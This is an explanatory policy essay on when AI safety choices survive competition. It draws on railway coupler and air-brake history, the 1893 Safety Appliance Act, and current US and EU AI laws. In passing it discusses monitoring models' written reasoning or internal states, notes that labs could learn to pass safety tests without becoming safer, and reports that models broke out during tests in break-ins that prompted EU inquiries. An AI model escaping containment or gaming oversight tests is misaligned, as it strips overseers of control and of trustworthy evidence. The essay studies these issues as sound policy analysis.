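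Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks written reasoning is too fragile to base a shared safety strategy on. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replies that labs shouldn't break a useful tool before they have a replacement. Labs could allow for both views by committing to protect people's ability to monitor a model instead of the written reasoning itself. A lab could then switch to monitoring internal states once an independent evaluator had confirmed that this caught at least as many problems as monitoring written reasoning.

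## Where can safety choices still change the outcome?

Labs would have to spend money to keep models easy to monitor, review agents' work, or train a model to refuse to help with a coup. Labs and governments have to choose among safeguards because they can't pursue them all at once.

### A test for a worthwhile choice

A safety choice is worth making if it matters to society, competition doesn't undo it, and its effect lasts. Training an assistant to use British spelling would probably survive competition for years, but it wouldn't make anyone safer. A lab's refusal to build more capable models would matter a great deal if it held, but rivals would soon undo it. A lab could spend heavily on reading one model's written reasoning, but that work would lose much of its value if the next model did most of its reasoning internally.

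Suppose a safeguard would prevent $100 million of harm a year if every AI system had it. If a lab's choice puts it into half of all systems for ten years, the choice prevents $500 million of harm. That falls to about $10 million if the safeguard would prevent only $2 million a year, if competition leaves it in only 1% of systems, or if it lasts only ten weeks. The calculation should count only systems that would otherwise lack the safeguard. If the market would have supplied it three years later anyway, the choice adds only three years of protection.

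A safety choice can be temporary and still change the outcome, as long as its effect lasts. Anthropic waited only about two months before selling a model of the same class as Claude Mythos Preview, but any software flaw that defenders fixed in that time stays fixed.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new but can't yet foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

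O'Reilly (2024), in *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money*, accepts that nobody can predict how a technology will develop, but thinks people can foresee harms caused by a company's incentives. Amazon's search results at first showed shoppers the best products, but the company later sold many of the top places to advertisers. O'Reilly reports that the most-clicked advertised products were on average 17% more expensive and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own algorithms. Amazon replied that the research misrepresented limited data, and the change is also easier to call predictable in hindsight. Still, knowing who pays for a product and who bears its risks can help show where to look for harm.

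Early action can make sense even if the harm is uncertain. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million to add today and $100 million after the technology has settled, and people will need it with probability *p*. Waiting costs $100 million × *p* on average, so adding it now is cheaper if *p* is above 10%. If the safeguard cost $60 million today, *p* would have to be above 60%. Any harm during the wait is another reason to act early, though waiting can reduce the risk of choosing the wrong safeguard.

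Developers should add cheap safeguards early, even against harms that may never happen, and demand better evidence before adding expensive ones. Governments can slow adoption to allow more time to gather that evidence. Siegmann (2023), in *Economics and AI Risk*, points to work by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman on how far to slow the adoption of a technology while people learn how dangerous it is. Slower adoption also keeps the technology easy to change for longer.

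### Why freight trains stayed dangerous

In the 1880s most American freight cars had link-and-pin couplers. To join two cars, a brakeman walked or ran between them, guided a metal link into place and dropped in a pin. Many men lost fingers or hands, and others fell under the wheels. To slow the train, brakemen climbed onto the roofs of the moving cars and set the brakes by hand.

Safer equipment already existed. Eli Janney patented an automatic coupler in 1873. Its two halves locked together when they met, like two hands with curled fingers (Hutchinson 2012, *A Dangerous Ride*), and a worker could release it with a lever at the side of the car. George Westinghouse's air brake let the driver brake the whole train from the locomotive. By 1889, 95% of passenger cars had air brakes, but less than 8% of freight cars did (Usselman 1984, *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*).

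Freight cars lagged partly because they travelled over many companies' lines. If a tenth of all cars had automatic couplers and railways mixed them at random, only one coupling in a hundred would join two such cars. A company that fitted the new equipment would pay the full cost and get little benefit until others did the same. Several western railways adopted air brakes for freight earlier, and Usselman notes that common ownership made it easier for them to act together.

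Injuries also cost the railways little. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* cites surveys from about 1900 in which families received compensation for only about half of the workers killed on the job. The average payment was about half a year's wages.

In 1886 and 1887 the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad hosted trials of freight brakes. On a long train, the air brakes at the front came on well before those at the back. Westinghouse enlarged the air pipe and altered a valve so that the brakes came on almost together. Railways then began fitting the improved brakes to more freight cars. The car builders' association agreed on a standard outline for automatic couplers so that couplers from different manufacturers would fit together.

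By 1893, about 300,000 of the 1.3 million US railway vehicles had automatic couplers. That year, coupling accidents killed 433 railway employees and injured 11,277. These figures come from *Prevention of Railroad Accidents* (McChord, 1913), an address by a member of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator.

### What the Safety Appliance Act added

On 2 March 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act. From 1898, cars in interstate traffic had to have couplers that locked on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. Trains also needed enough power brakes for the driver to control their speed. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) describes a $100 fine for each offence. The Act also stopped railways from arguing that an injured worker had accepted the risk of illegal equipment by staying in the job.

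Railways that complied could refuse noncompliant cars. Exchanging cars with other companies had discouraged railways from adopting early, but now a railway that delayed could lose traffic.

Many railways said the depression of the mid-1890s had left them unable to pay for the equipment, and the commission extended the deadline to August 1900. By mid-1901 about 98% of freight cars had automatic couplers, according to Hutchinson. McDonald gives these figures for coupling accidents among trainmen, who did most of the coupling. The last column is calculated from the others.

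| Year | Trainmen employed | Killed | Injured | Killed or injured per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 50 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 147 | 4,698 | 30 |
| 1902 | 225,422 | 141 | 2,457 | 12 |
| 1904 | 253,834 | 269 | 3,506 | 15 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 12 |

Market forces produced some of this change. Webb's *The Economics Of Railroad Construction* reports that less than 8% of railway equipment had automatic couplers in 1889, so the share had roughly tripled by 1893. If the odds that a vehicle had one had kept growing at the same rate, the share would have reached 98% in about 1909. On this estimate, the Act brought the change forward by about eight years. The estimate is rough because it relies on data from only two years. Some railways may have bought couplers early because they expected a law, and the depression would have slowed others, so the market alone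 might have taken longer.

Britain, where the Act didn't apply, provides a rough comparison. Between 1889 and 1901, the rate of trainmen's deaths in coupling accidents fell 55% in the United States, from 1.73 to 0.78 per thousand, and 21% in Britain, from 0.94 to 0.74, according to Aldrich's figures. British railways were safer to begin with and so had less room to improve, but the steeper American decline suggests that the new equipment made a large difference.

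The Act also needed inspectors. The commission appointed its first in 1899 and had 31 by 1913. In 1904 inspectors found defects in about 31% of the cars they examined, and more trainmen died in coupling accidents that year than in 1902. By 1911 the share of cars with defects had fallen to about 4%.

Enforcement was easier because the equipment eventually paid for itself. McChord credits it with making longer and heavier trains possible. Railways could cooperate without a law when they expected to gain from it. For example, *Interchanging Parts* (Glock, 2024) describes how they introduced common time zones in 1883. A safeguard that protects strangers and never earns its owner money would need stricter enforcement than couplers did.

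### Four ways to act

A lab or standards body can add a cheap feature before an industry's defaults settle, when a few early sales can still decide which design wins, as in Arthur's model. For example, a tool protocol could require agents to pass on the identity of the person they work for, and labs could decide how their models behave in a crisis before buyers form firm expectations. This works only if others copy the feature and users can't easily remove it, as they can from an open-weight model. It can also go wrong if people choose different features. Some states required automatic couplers before 1893, but railways in different states adopted different types, which McChord thought increased the danger.

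Researchers can also make safety cheaper. Suppose monitoring an agent costs 10 cents a task and prevents harm worth 4 cents to the company and 30 cents to outsiders. The company won't pay for it, although society would gain 24 cents. If research cuts the cost to 3 cents, the company will pay for monitoring even if no law requires it. Westinghouse's improvements similarly helped air brakes spread. But lower costs won't persuade a company that gets no benefit from a safety measure. And in Gan's model, labs that spend more on safety also race faster.

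Labs could also share the cost of this research. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) suggests that labs test one another's models, share incident reports and pool computing power for safety work. Labs may hesitate because American antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, so Felstead proposes legal protection for cooperation on safety.

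Courts, insurers and buyers can make carelessness more expensive. Aldrich estimates that a worker's death might have cost a railway about $200 before a federal liability law of 1908 and $2,000 afterwards. A safety measure that cost $1,000 for each death it prevented would have saved a railway money only after the law. Large companies set up safety departments, and the death rate among railway employees fell steadily after 1910. But when states later made employers insure against injuries, small firms paid much the same premium whatever their accident rate, so they had little reason to improve. An insurer covering AI would likewise need to know which customers were careful so that it could charge them less.

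Liability is weakest against catastrophes that would bankrupt the company and against harms that victims can't trace to it. Buyers can demand safeguards before any harm occurs, but the US Department of Defense's dispute with Anthropic shows that a powerful buyer may instead demand fewer safeguards.

Finally, a government can bind every rival with the same rule, so that nobody gains by skipping the safeguard. This is the most promising approach for a safeguard that will always cost money, but the rule has to be clear enough to enforce. The 1893 Act required power brakes on a "sufficient" number of cars, which proved too vague. In 1903 Congress set a minimum of 50% of cars, and the commission had raised it to 85% by 1910. The White House Accord is voluntary, so it doesn't bind every lab as Gan's common rule on speed would.

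### What current AI laws change

The three main American state laws rely heavily on disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes the California and New York laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the audits in Illinois.

| Law | Main requirements | What it makes harder | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days | Hiding an accident or quietly dropping a promise | The reward for releasing first |
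| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, for developers with revenue above $500 million | Delaying bad news | The same reward, and smaller developers' incentives |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 | Claiming safeguards that don't exist | Much of the gain from speed, and everything that happens before the first audit |
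| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce their risks | Selling a risky model in Europe without adequate precautions | Possibly, risks during internal research |

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The European Commission can fine one up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion. If skipping a safeguard saved a lab with Anthropic's revenue $50 million and carried a 10% chance of the maximum fine, the expected fine would be $100,000 in New York and $200 million in Europe, so only the European fine would change the lab's decision. Actual fines may be far below the maximum.

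The Commission can also demand documents, test models and require a developer to reduce risks. According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), in October 2026 its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the summer's break-ins, after deciding that the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

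Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and the models broke out during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption covers such tests, the Act does little to make labs more careful before a model goes on sale, which is when these break-ins happened.

Enforcement also requires enough staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

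### Could early rules do harm?

Critics of regulation worry that an early rule will lock in a weak safeguard. *The Wrong Track*, from the law and economics think tank ICLE, makes a similar case against a bill that would set crew sizes and detector standards for American railways. The pro-market Mercatus Center finds that additional rail safety rules have had relatively little effect since 1980. Aldrich also thinks many rules after 1900 achieved little, because they dealt with smaller risks than couplers and brakes did.

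The 1893 Act reduced the danger of lock-in by specifying what a coupler had to do without requiring railways to buy a particular design. Manufacturers could keep improving the mechanism as long as the couplers fitted together. An AI rule could similarly require monitors to catch a certain share of dangerous actions in a test, whether they read a model's words or its internal activity. The test would still need regular revision, because labs could learn to pass it without becoming safer.

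Differences between state laws matter less for AI incident reporting than they did for railway couplers. A lab can comply with both California's and New York's laws by reporting every incident within 72 hours, but a railway couldn't fit two incompatible couplers to the same end of a car.

Rules can also favour large companies. Compliance costs of $10 million a year would take 10% of revenue for a developer with $100 million in sales, but only about 0.015% for Anthropic. New York's revenue threshold spares small developers this cost, but it also exempts a small lab that releases a dangerous model. A threshold based on what a model can do would close that gap, though someone would have to pay for the testing. Having fewer competitors might slow the race in Gan's model, but it would also raise prices and concentrate power.

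Large companies may also try to write the rules themselves. In 1893 Congress let the railways' association propose a standard height for couplers, but told the Interstate Commerce Commission to set one if the association missed a deadline. Governments could use AI labs' expertise in the same way without letting the labs block a standard.

The remaining worry is that strict rules will drive AI work abroad. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains that the EU's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever it is based. A lab that moved its researchers abroad would still have to comply or give up its European customers. If Europe provided a fifth of its revenue and compliance cost 2% of its total revenue, it would probably stay in the European market. But it might add the required safeguards only to the version it sold there.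 And a foreign developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing in Europe has little to lose from a European fine.
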